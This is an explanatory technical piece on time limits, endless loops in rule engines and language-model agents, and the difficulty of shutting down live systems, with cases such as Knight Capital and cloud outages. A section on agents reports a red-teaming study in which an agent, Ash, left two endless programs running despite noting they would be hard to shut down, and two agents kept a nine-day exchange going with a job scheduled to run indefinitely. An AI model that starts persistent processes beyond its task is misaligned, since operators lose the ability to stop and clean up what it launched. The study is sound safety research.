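If nobody knows how long a run needs, a good method is to start with a short time limit and double it after each failure. Suppose a proof needs 9 seconds. Attempts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds fail, which uses 15 seconds, and the fifth attempt, with a limit of 16, succeeds after 9. The total is 24 seconds, about 2.7 times as long as a single run with a high enough limit.

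If a system starts over with twice the time budget whenever a run times out, the total time is less than four times what the successful run needs, as long as the first budget isn't more than that run needs. The last budget is less than twice the time needed, because half of it was too little, and the failed budgets add up to less than the last one. Starting at one second and adding a second each time takes much longer. A proof that needs 9 seconds takes 45 in total, and one that needs 1,000 takes about 500,000, compared with about 2,000 for doubling.

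A system that doubles its budget after each failed attempt needs an upper limit, because a run that never ends will exceed any budget. Doubling also suits reasoning better than taking actions. If a failed attempt has already sent a payment, the next attempt may send it again.

A long time limit can cause widespread failures when many requests share a machine. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 workers that receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so only about 100 workers are busy. If 5 percent of requests never finish and the limit is 100 seconds, those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 workers, and about 80 percent of all requests would fail. With a limit of one second, they would occupy only 50 workers. Google advises against limits several orders of magnitude longer than the usual running time, but warns that short limits make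 longer-running requests fail every time.

### Limits inside limits

Limits that are modest individually can allow a lot of work in combination. In another of Google's examples, a user's request passes through three layers of software to a database, and each layer tries up to four times before it gives up. Each attempt by one layer can cause four attempts by the layer below, so one click can produce 64 calls (4 × 4 × 4) to a database that is already overloaded.

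A limit on each run doesn't limit the total work when rule engines call one another. If each run has a budget of 1,000 firings and each firing can start another engine with its own budget, three levels allow a billion firings. A shared budget prevents this. In Ethereum, a program that calls another passes on part of its remaining computation budget, called gas, so the nested programs together can't use more than the original limit.

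Deadlines can work in the same way. Google's example starts with 30 seconds for the whole request. The first server uses 7 seconds and passes on a deadline of 23 seconds, and the second uses 4 and passes on 19. If each server sets its own deadline instead, one can keep working long after the user has given up. Suppose the first server allows 10 seconds, and the second uses 8 of them before giving a third server a fresh 20. If the third starts work 5 seconds later, it has 15 seconds left by its own deadline, although the first server stopped waiting 3 seconds ago.

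Retries need a shared limit too. Google suggests allowing each server program, for example, 60 retries a minute, after which any request that needs a retry fails.

### Runs that need more time

Any fixed limit will also end some runs that would have finished. Progress gives the example of a rule that keeps triggering itself until a cargo's weight reaches 21. Corticon's default limit of 100 repetitions is enough for that, but if the target were 200 and the rule added 1 each time, the engine would stop a correct run about halfway. Progress advises raising the limit when longer loops are needed. This makes sense for a single job, but raising the limit for the whole system also lets every endless loop run longer.

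Some tasks can avoid the problem by using an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer soon after it starts and improves it for as long as it runs. For example, a van's route through 20 stops has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, far too many to try. The program can start with any order and keep swapping stops whenever that shortens the route, so if it is cut off, it returns the best route so far. Some programs also calculate a minimum length that no route can beat. If that minimum is 100 kilometres and the best route so far is 104, stopping now gives a route at most 4 kilometres longer than the shortest one. This approach doesn't help with a question like whether Dee is barred, because an unfinished proof doesn't answer it.

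A program can also save its progress so that a later run can continue from it. If the rules only add facts and contain no negation, everything the engine has stored is correct and a new run can start from it. Otherwise the engine may have to save the agenda too. Google recommends that a server doing a long catch-up job check its deadline just after saving its progress, so that stopping there doesn't waste the work. With saved progress, the 9-second proof would take 9 seconds plus the time spent saving, however many budgets it used up.

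The remaining option is to ask a person. When a run reaches a limit, SWI-Prolog can print a warning and carry on, stop with an error, or suspend the run and open an interactive session. Programmers can also add code that raises the limit and lets the run continue. Silk, the system Andersen and colleagues describe, has tools that analyse a record of the run, which can help people see why it hasn't finished.

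A person asked to approve more time may get into the habit of always saying yes if they can't see which rules are firing and what is growing. Other systems may also be waiting for the answer. A check that must come before every trade leaves no time to ask anyone, so its designers have to decide in advance whether an unfinished check blocks the trade.

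## Endless loops in language-model agents

A language-model agent runs on one fixed rule: while the model's reply asks for a tool, run the tool and call the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the run might go like this:

1. The program sends the model the request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools.
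2. The model replies with a tool call, a command that prints the README file.
3. The program runs the command, adds the call and its output to the text, and sends everything to the model again.
4. The model replies with a call that edits the file. The program makes the edit and calls the model once more.
5. The model replies with a message to the user and no tool call, so the program stops.

A turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls it generates. A programmer can tell from the code exactly what the rule does, but not how many turns a task will take. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

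Most agents have much the same loop. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and listed seven that use an ordinary "while" loop. In another, Cline, a function calls itself after each tool use. Only Agentless has no agent loop, because it runs a fixed sequence of scripts that call the model at set points.

### What carries over from rule engines

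An agent can get stuck in the same ways as a rule engine. Suppose a program has two tests that contradict each other. The agent edits the code to pass the first test, which makes the second fail, then edits it to pass the second, which makes the first fail. The code alternates between two versions, as the heater alternated between on and off.

The methods for predicting such loops work less well for language-model agents. The heater's rules have explicit conditions, so a solver can work out that both apply at 20 degrees, but no formula describes when a model will stop calling tools.

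Checking for a repeated state also fails to detect a loop. The code may return to an earlier version, but the text the model reads now includes the record of every previous attempt, so the complete state is new each time. This record can help, because the model, unlike the heater rules, may respond to it by trying something else or stopping.

A checker that compares only tool calls may wrongly flag an agent that makes the same call every minute while waiting for a long build to finish. It may also miss a stuck agent that words its search slightly differently each time.

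The length of a run alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck. For every coding agent in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent, but harder tasks produce longer runs whether or not the agent succeeds. On one task, two agents each took 32 steps. One recovered from a series of failed fixes and passed the test, and the other never recovered.

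A termination proof is still possible if the program limits the number of turns. With a limit of 50, the number of turns left is a whole number that falls with every turn, so the loop must end whatever the model writes. The proof also requires each turn to end. A length limit on replies ensures that the model's reply ends, but a command can hang forever, so tools need time limits too. The Codex tool for running commands accepts a time limit with each command.

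### Repetition inside a single reply

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, including what it has just written. This is another loop, and it can get stuck. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the length limit. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a reply as a persistent loop only if it repeats itself and reaches the limit, because a model may restate an equation once or twice and then finish normally.

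In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. How often the models looped depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely one, the smallest model in one family looped in 76 percent of replies and the largest in 37 percent. A small model trained to imitate a larger one looped in 30 percent of replies, compared with 4 percent for the larger model. The small model looped in 51 percent of replies to the hardest problems and 13 percent of replies to the easiest.

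They explain the gap between student and teacher with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in its working, the teacher takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. If the student can't tell the right step from four other plausible ones, it learns to give each of the five a 14 percent chance. The restatement is easy to learn and keeps its 30 percent, so it becomes the most likely choice. At temperature zero, the student restates the fact, returns to the same point, and restates it again.

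A higher temperature breaks the loop because the student sometimes picks another option, but the right step still has only a 14 percent chance. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the student needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. In the tests, looping largely disappeared at high temperature, but the small models' replies remained much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

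Larger commercial models loop less. For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 to 7 percent. Neither of these 2025 models looped on two ordinary benchmarks in the same study. Duan and colleagues also found that in loops made of sentences, a model repeats the same ideas in different words before it repeats the wording exactly. A check for repeated wording therefore catches these loops late.

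Software can discourage repetition by making recently used tokens less likely, but a lot of correct text is repetitive. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a test in which a strong penalty of this kind ruined a small model's programming. In 22 of 30 attempts at one task, the model wrote increasingly broken code until it reached the length limit. A milder penalty left the code intact but did not reliably prevent loops. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that its developers found components inside their models that cause endless repetition. These components were also active in normal repetition, so the developers decided not to suppress them during training.

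*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes looping as especially visible in long chats, in small local models, and in models compressed to save memory. Agents built on small local models will probably loop more often than the results for commercial models suggest.

The length limit ends the loop inside the reply, but it leaves the program with a reply that breaks off in the middle. If the program resends the request whenever this happens, it can get stuck in a loop of its own.

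### What a long run costs

The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends the whole history each time. Suppose the first call reads 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000. The second call reads 3,000, the third 4,000, and the hundredth 101,000. The total for *n* turns is:

`2,000 × n + 1,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2`

| Turns | Tokens read in total | Cost at $3 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
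| 10 | 65,000 | $0.20 |
| 100 | 5.15 million | $15 |
| 200 | 20.3 million | $61 |

The last turns of a loop cost far more than the first, so doubling the number of turns from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the cost. A turn limit is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on tokens or money.

Providers can reduce the work through prompt caching, which reuses saved computation for text the model has already processed. According to Bolin, computation then grows in proportion to the number of turns. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the old one, so changing the list of tools during a run can make the model process everything again.

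The bill can still grow faster than the number of turns. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for saved text, 100 turns cost the same as about 606,000 ordinary tokens and 200 turns cost the same as 2.2 million, more than three and a half times as much.

Every model also has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. The run in the example would fill a 200,000-token window after about 200 turns. One of the agents Rombaut studied, mini-swe-agent, crashes at that point, which is a crude way to end an endless loop.

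Codex and most of the other agents avoid the crash by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version, often a summary. This lets long tasks finish but also removes the accidental limit. If compaction cuts the history to 20,000 tokens each time it reaches 200,000, the run can go on forever, at an average of about 110,000 tokens a turn. If the summary omits that a fix has already failed, the agent may try it again. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, calls the model again after each summary to check whether the summary has lost important information.

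### Turn limits and the loops they miss

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop and connect the tools. Most frameworks let developers limit how many times the loop repeats. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the loop in the Agents SDK stops with an error if a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI have similar settings.

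The coding agents that Rombaut studied have built-in limits. AutoCodeRover allows 15 rounds of searching, and Prometheus caps the number of steps in each part of its workflow. Codex can start further agents, but it removes the tools for doing so at a set depth of nesting. When a secondary agent in Gemini CLI runs out of time, the program gives it one last turn to report its findings, so it may still produce a usable answer.

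A limit helps only if it covers the loop that gets stuck. A ten-turn limit on drafting an answer, for example, won't end the run if a second model keeps rejecting the drafts and the program keeps starting again.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool called IAL-SCAN to find such gaps (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"). It analyses an agent's Python code without running it:

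1. It lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in the code, and the places where stored text grows. It also includes models of how eight common frameworks behave, since a developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later.
2. It turns the list into a graph, with arrows showing how one part of the program leads to another.
3. It looks for paths that lead back to where they started. It keeps a path only if the agent can reach it and if each round makes a costly call, performs some other agent action or adds to the stored text.
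4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining cases and filters out those that look harmless.

The first three steps resemble Baralis and Widom's arrow test for database rules. But a loop's conditions often depend on what a model writes, so IAL-SCAN can't dismiss the loop by examining them and looks for a limit instead.

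Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 projects. Step 4 left 340 suspicious paths in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 68 flaws in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, in which a limit existed but was hard to find. One program, for example, relied on its framework's default of three rounds.

| What repeats without an effective limit | Confirmed flaws |
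|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected reply | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow that lead back to earlier steps | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent as new input | 7 |
| Restarts, delegation to other agents, or repeated evaluation | 5 |

One of the flaws is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for other developers. The code calls the model in a loop with no limit, which ends only when a reply contains text or a tool call. After an empty reply, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. This is a sensible way to handle an occasional empty reply, but if a fault makes every reply empty, the program will keep calling the model forever, and the conversation will get longer each time. Limiting the loop to, say, five attempts would fix it.

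These 68 cases are flaws in code, and Hou and colleagues did not observe any of them causing an endless loop. The NVIDIA loop may end at the first attempt nearly every time. The study therefore shows that developers leave out limits, but not how often agents get stuck as a result. A web page, support ticket or other outside text that an agent reads can also push it into a loop.

The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those scanned, and that figure is a minimum. To look for flaws that IAL-SCAN had missed, the researchers ran two other AI-based methods on the 264 projects with suspicious paths and reviewed 239 places that only those methods had flagged. Seven were real flaws, including tool loops that developers had written by hand and conversations between agents with no turn limit. The researchers did not check the other 6,285 projects this way. IAL-SCAN also covers only Python and eight frameworks,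 and it can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that don't appear in the code.

IAL-SCAN's results vary somewhat between runs because it uses a language model for filtering. In two repeat runs on the same 340 paths, it found 64 and 60 of the 68 flaws. Without the filter, it found all 68 but also raised 272 false alarms.

### Loops in everyday use

At Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, used a language model to classify about 42,800 runs from five weeks of normal use. It flagged loops in 5.2 percent of them. They define a loop broadly, with signs that include three or more similar tool calls in a row, repeated edits to the same file, and long reasoning that makes no progress. Many of these runs may have ended on their own, and some of the flags are probably wrong, since the researchers required only 80 percent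 of a classifier's flags to be correct.

More capable models did not always loop less. The classifier found loops in 2.2 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.6 percent of runs with Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Opus was more capable and better at following instructions, but developers may have given it harder tasks.

Meta's remedy, Wink, is a second model that reviews the run every few turns. If it detects a problem, it adds a message advising the agent to do something else, for example to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. In the category that includes loops, the agent recovered in 94 percent of cases after a single message, and in 74 percent of runs that needed several.

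Those figures probably overstate how much Wink helps, because some agents would have recovered without it. The researchers noticed cases in which the agent had corrected itself before the advice arrived. Comparisons with agents that received no advice show a smaller effect. In one comparison, the share of checks that detected a problem of any kind fell from 18.6 to 15.1 percent. In a 15-day trial, Wink reduced the number of tokens per session by 5.3 percent.

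Among the failures that the researchers examined by hand, the most common reason, at 37 percent, was that the agent ignored the advice. Such a message can save a worthwhile run, but only if the model responds to it, so the program still needs to enforce a limit itself.

### Agents that keep each other going

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own servers, email accounts and access to a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher, who did not own the agents, tried four times to start an endless loop.

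In the first, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes while checking less and less often, and stopped.

The second request was designed so that each check would change the file Ash was checking. Ash avoided that loop by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Both programs were endless loops. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash replied that this would waste resources and be hard to shut down. It left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

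In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, which worked, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. As with the two heater rules, each instruction is reasonable by itself, but each answer triggers the next. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which the agents designed a protocol for working together. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

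The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the agent in the cost example reads in its first ten turns. At that rate, a spending limit would have taken a very long time to trigger. These were deliberate tests on a handful of agents, so they can't show how often such loops happen by accident.

People can also find it hard to tell whether agents are in an endless loop. The idea for these tests came from an earlier incident in which two agents kept replying to each other and the alarmed owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so there was no endless loop.

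A turn limit on the whole nine-day conversation would have ended it. It would not have stopped Ash's two monitoring programs, which didn't need the model once they were running. Flux's scheduled job could also start again after a run reached its limit. To clean up, the owner would have to find everything the agents had started and stop each piece separately.

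## Why a live system is hard to shut down

Suppose a rule engine pays a company's suppliers. It takes invoices from a queue, checks them against its rules and sends payment instructions to the bank. One afternoon a faulty rule makes it pay the same invoices again and again, and an operator sends a command to stop it. This is a live shutdown, which means stopping a system while it is doing work that others depend on. The command sets off a chain of events:

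1. It travels over the company's network to the machine that runs the engine.
2. The engine stops, possibly in the middle of a payment.
3. Payments that the bank has already accepted go through anyway.
4. A supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they fail, finds the engine missing and starts it again.
5. The queue gives the new copy every invoice that the old one did not finish.
6. Programs that rely on the engine, such as the one that tells suppliers when to expect their money, begin to fail or repeat their requests.

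The shutdown can go wrong at any of these points.

### Commands that don't arrive

Operators usually send commands over the same networks and machines that the runaway system is using up. This is how OpenAI's engineers lost access to their control plane in 2024, and a similar dependence kept Cloudflare's engineers out of their control panel in 2019. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had no way to guarantee engineers access in such a case.

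Losing the monitoring tools can be as bad as losing the controls. On 7 December 2021, a routine expansion of one AWS service set off a surge of connections between two AWS networks. According to AWS (2021), the surge overwhelmed the devices joining the networks at 7:30 am, and the resulting delays caused more connection attempts, which kept the devices congested. The operators' live monitoring data crossed the same link, so they had to work from logs. These showed errors in the system that looks up network addresses, and the operators spent until 9:28 am moving the lookup traffic elsewhere, which helped some services but did not end the congestion. The tools for installing changes also ran on the affected network, and the devices did not fully recover until 2:22 pm.

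On 2 June 2019, faulty maintenance software shut down the programs that control Google's network in several places at once. Google Cloud (2019) reports that an alert reached engineers within two minutes, but their tools had to compete for the remaining network capacity. Google had a backup plan for losing its tools, which included sending engineers to secure facilities built to survive catastrophes. The plan worked, but travel took time, and 76 minutes passed before the engineers found the cause and halted the maintenance software.

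A stop command can also arrive and have no effect. Many engines check for one only between firings, so, like a firing limit, it can't end an endless loop inside one rule's action. Operating systems therefore offer a forced kill, which works even if the program doesn't respond but gives it no chance to finish what it was doing. Kubernetes first sends a program a stop signal, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and then kills it if it is still running.

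### Stopping in the middle of a job

Suppose the payment engine handles each invoice in three steps. It marks the invoice "in progress", sends the instruction to the bank, and marks the invoice "paid". If the operator kills it after the second step, the bank has the instruction but the invoice is still marked "in progress". The invoice would be marked the same way if the engine had stopped before sending anything. A new copy of the engine can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to risk either paying twice or not paying at all. Marking the invoice "paid" before sending the instruction doesn't solve the problem, because an engine that stops between those steps leaves an unpaid invoice marked "paid".

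A rule engine is easier to stop safely when all its changes are in a single database. The database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the engine crashes or is killed partway through, the database undoes the changes made so far. But undoing them can take about as long as making them, so if a transaction has run for an hour, the records may be unusable for another hour.

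Until then, other programs may have to wait. A lock stops other programs from changing a record while one program works on it, and a dead engine can't release its locks. The database usually releases them when its connection to the engine breaks. But if the whole machine disappears, the database may not detect the break for a long time. By default, Linux waits two hours before it checks whether a silent connection is still alive. An operator who cuts the power to a runaway engine may therefore leave the supplier accounts it was working on locked.

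Stopping a program can also destroy information that exists only while it runs. In Google's 2019 outage, the network control programs lost their configuration when all their copies in a location stopped. At 1:01 pm, engineers halted the maintenance software at fault, which prevented further damage but did not restore the network. They had to rebuild the configuration and began to distribute it at 2:03 pm. Full service returned at 4:10 pm.

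### Effects that continue after the stop

Once the bank has accepted a payment, stopping the engine doesn't cancel it. The company has to reverse each duplicate separately, and a supplier may be slow to return the money. Stopping the engine also doesn't recall emails, parcels that have left the warehouse, or requests already sent to other companies' systems.

Nuclear reactors have a physical version of this problem. Splitting uranium atoms releases heat and leaves radioactive fragments. Operators can end the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6.5 percent of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, 1.5 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. A reactor that produced 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 45 megawatts an hour after shutdown, enough to boil away about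 70 tonnes of water per hour. Operators can't stop the decay, so they have to keep cooling the reactor.

On 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. Although the shutdown worked, the tsunami that followed knocked out power to the cooling systems, and all three cores melted.

A nuclear reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, but engineers can calculate the amount in advance and build pumps to match. By contrast, the operator of a runaway payment engine may not know how many instructions it has sent, or to whom.

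### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One morning Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

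The program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Each trade reduced the number of shares left to trade, so the loop had to end.

Changes over nine years removed that guarantee:

- **2003.** Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
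- **2005.** Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete.
- **July 2012.** Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code at the same time. But a technician left one of the eight SMARS servers out of the installation, and nobody checked the work.

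On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August. From about 8:01 am, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly, while the eighth sent small orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of orders to the exchanges and more than 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each customer order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies.

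Soon after the market opened, senior staff could see that something was wrong. Unexplained trades were building up in an account Knight used for trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. If the trades had arrived at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in under a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out which system was responsible.

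Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and the system kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, the team undid the latest change, usually a sensible first step, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The problem got worse because the old version was the faulty one, and the flag on incoming orders now switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

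By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which means it sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Stopping the program left these positions in place, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute of runaway trading. The trading also affected other traders, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up more than half of the trading in them.

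The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation, or a system that treated the 97 emails as alerts, could have prevented this. It also found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to review its controls. In October 2011, another of its systems used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders.

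### Automatic restarts

Most large systems restart failed programs automatically, because many failures are temporary and restarting fixes them. But the software that does the restarting may treat a deliberate stop as a failure. A Kubernetes controller, for example, will replace any copy of a program that somebody kills. To stop the program for good, an operator has to set the number of copies the controller maintains to zero. An operator who does not know this may kill a runaway reasoning engine repeatedly without stopping it.

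Queues can also bring the fault back. A queue typically keeps each item until a program confirms that it has finished processing the item, so that a crash doesn't lose work. If one invoice causes the fault, the engine never confirms that invoice, and the queue sends it to the next copy of the engine.

In *Vicious Cycles in Distributed Software Systems*, Qian, Fan and colleagues searched 13,455 bug reports from 13 widely used open-source systems and identified 33 cases in which a failure caused more failures of the same kind. In 22 percent of these, the software kept retrying an input that caused an error. In 60 percent, the error-handling code interfered with other work and made it fail too.

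One reported case resembles a rule that triggers itself. Hadoop, a system for storing data across many machines, has a central server that expects regular signals from the others. If a machine's signal is late, the central server treats the machine as dead and arranges new copies of its data. In a cluster of 600 machines, one missed signal set off so much copying that the central server could not receive signals from healthy machines. It declared those dead too, which created more copying, until the whole cluster crashed.

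A policy engine at Google got into a restart loop on 12 June 2025. The engine checks each request to Google's cloud services against rules about permissions and usage limits. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The engine had no code for handling the blanks, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report to its customers about the failure.

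Google had built a kill switch, which it called a red button, for the new part of the engine. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of the engine restarted together, without the random delays commonly used to spread out requests, that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Engineers had to limit how fast new copies started, and the longest delay was about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

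### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can stay overloaded after the cause of the overload has gone. Bronson and colleagues called such cases metastable failures and set out a framework for them in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and users send 800. If no reply arrives within a second, the user's program sends the request again, up to three attempts in all. The server works through its queue in order, including requests whose senders have given up.

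1. On a normal day, replies come quickly and nobody retries.
2. A news event raises demand to 1,500 requests a second. The queue grows by 500 a second, and after two seconds it holds a full second's work. Replies now start to arrive too late.
3. Users' programs retry. Each request leads to three attempts, so the load climbs towards 4,500 a second.
4. The news event passes and users again send 800 requests a second. But the queue is still long, replies are still late, and each request still leads to three attempts. The load is 2,400 a second.

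The server is working at full speed, but nearly all its replies go to programs that have stopped waiting. It will stay in this state until somebody intervenes, and many reasonable interventions are too weak:

| Action | New requests per second | Attempts per request | Load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 800 | 3 | 2,400 | Still overloaded |
| Double the server's capacity to 2,000 | 800 | 3 | 2,400 | Still overloaded |
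| Turn away half the users | 400 | 3 | 1,200 | Still overloaded |
| Turn away five users in eight | 300 | 3 | 900 | Recovers |
| Switch off retries | 800 | 1 | 800 | Recovers |

Without extra capacity or a change to the retries, the queue clears only if new requests fall below about 333 a second, which is the capacity of 1,000 divided by three attempts per request. Once the queue is empty, replies are prompt again and the load can return to 800 requests a second.

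Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general version of this threshold. A system always recovers once the cause has gone if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. With unlimited retries, no load is low enough to guarantee recovery. Staying below the threshold would leave two-thirds of the example server's capacity idle, and most operators choose to run closer to full capacity.

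Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often such failures cause serious outages. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had four of the public cases, and at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade were of this kind. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In more than half, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

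Companies usually publish reports only on their worst outages, so these lengths are weak evidence about milder cases. Huang and colleagues also had to judge some cases from incomplete descriptions. But their explanation for the long outages fits the worked example. Engineers tend to fix the original cause first, and if they don't recognise the loop, they can't tell how far to reduce the load.

One AWS system manages the physical servers that customers rent space on. It holds a lease on each server, a permission that expires unless the system renews it using a database called DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault made the database unreachable at 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025, and leases began to expire. Programs already running on the servers were unharmed, but customers could not start new ones.

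Engineers restored the database at 2:25 am. The manager then tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers at once. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and the manager put them back in the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am, every server had a lease again. Delayed work then caused trouble in other systems, and new launches were not fully back to normal until 1:50 pm.

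To help predict these failures, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, a server whose queue could hold 150 requests did not recover in the remaining 30 minutes of the run. With a limit of 35, it recovered. A full queue of 150 takes about 15 seconds to work through, so every reply comes too late, whereas 35 requests take only 3.5 seconds. The longer queue kept the server from recovering, even though it looks safer because it turns fewer requests away.

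*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies make a system vulnerable. Its mathematical model takes seconds to run, so engineers can try many settings before testing a few on a real system. The model relies on rough averages, and its predictions get worse as retries multiply. The paper covers only retry storms, the kind of overload in the worked example.

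In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom, caused by a circle of parts that each recover well alone but disturb one another, much like the two heater rules. The program keeps retrying to get its answer while the server works through its queue, and each hinders the other. The failure doesn't have to look like overload. In a case from a large gaming company, the number of active servers kept going up and down.

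Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend serving new requests before retries. In the worked example, the 800 new requests a second would then fit within the server's capacity of 1,000 and get prompt replies, so they would not lead to more retries. The remaining capacity of 200 a second would go to the backlog. This prevents the failure without rejecting any requests, but engineers have to build it in beforehand. According to the incident reports Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, only drastic measures such as restarting the system or cutting off communication have ended a failure already under way.

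### Systems that depend on the one being stopped

When a program stops, the systems around it often move its work elsewhere, and that can spread the damage. On 12 November 2026 a fault in Microsoft's servers disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services for about 24 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that a software defect had gone unnoticed for months, until traffic was heavy and about 14 percent of server capacity was offline for other reasons. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic to healthy servers around the world, which spread the problem, and a mechanism that should have contained it also failed.

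Engineers had to restart the affected servers before installing the repair and again afterwards to activate it. According to Kiến Thức's *Microsoft mất gần 24 giờ vì vòng lặp quá tải máy chủ*, a Vietnamese news report, they could not restart all the servers at once because the returning servers could have been overloaded with requests. Microsoft brought capacity back in stages and checked that the system was stable after each one.

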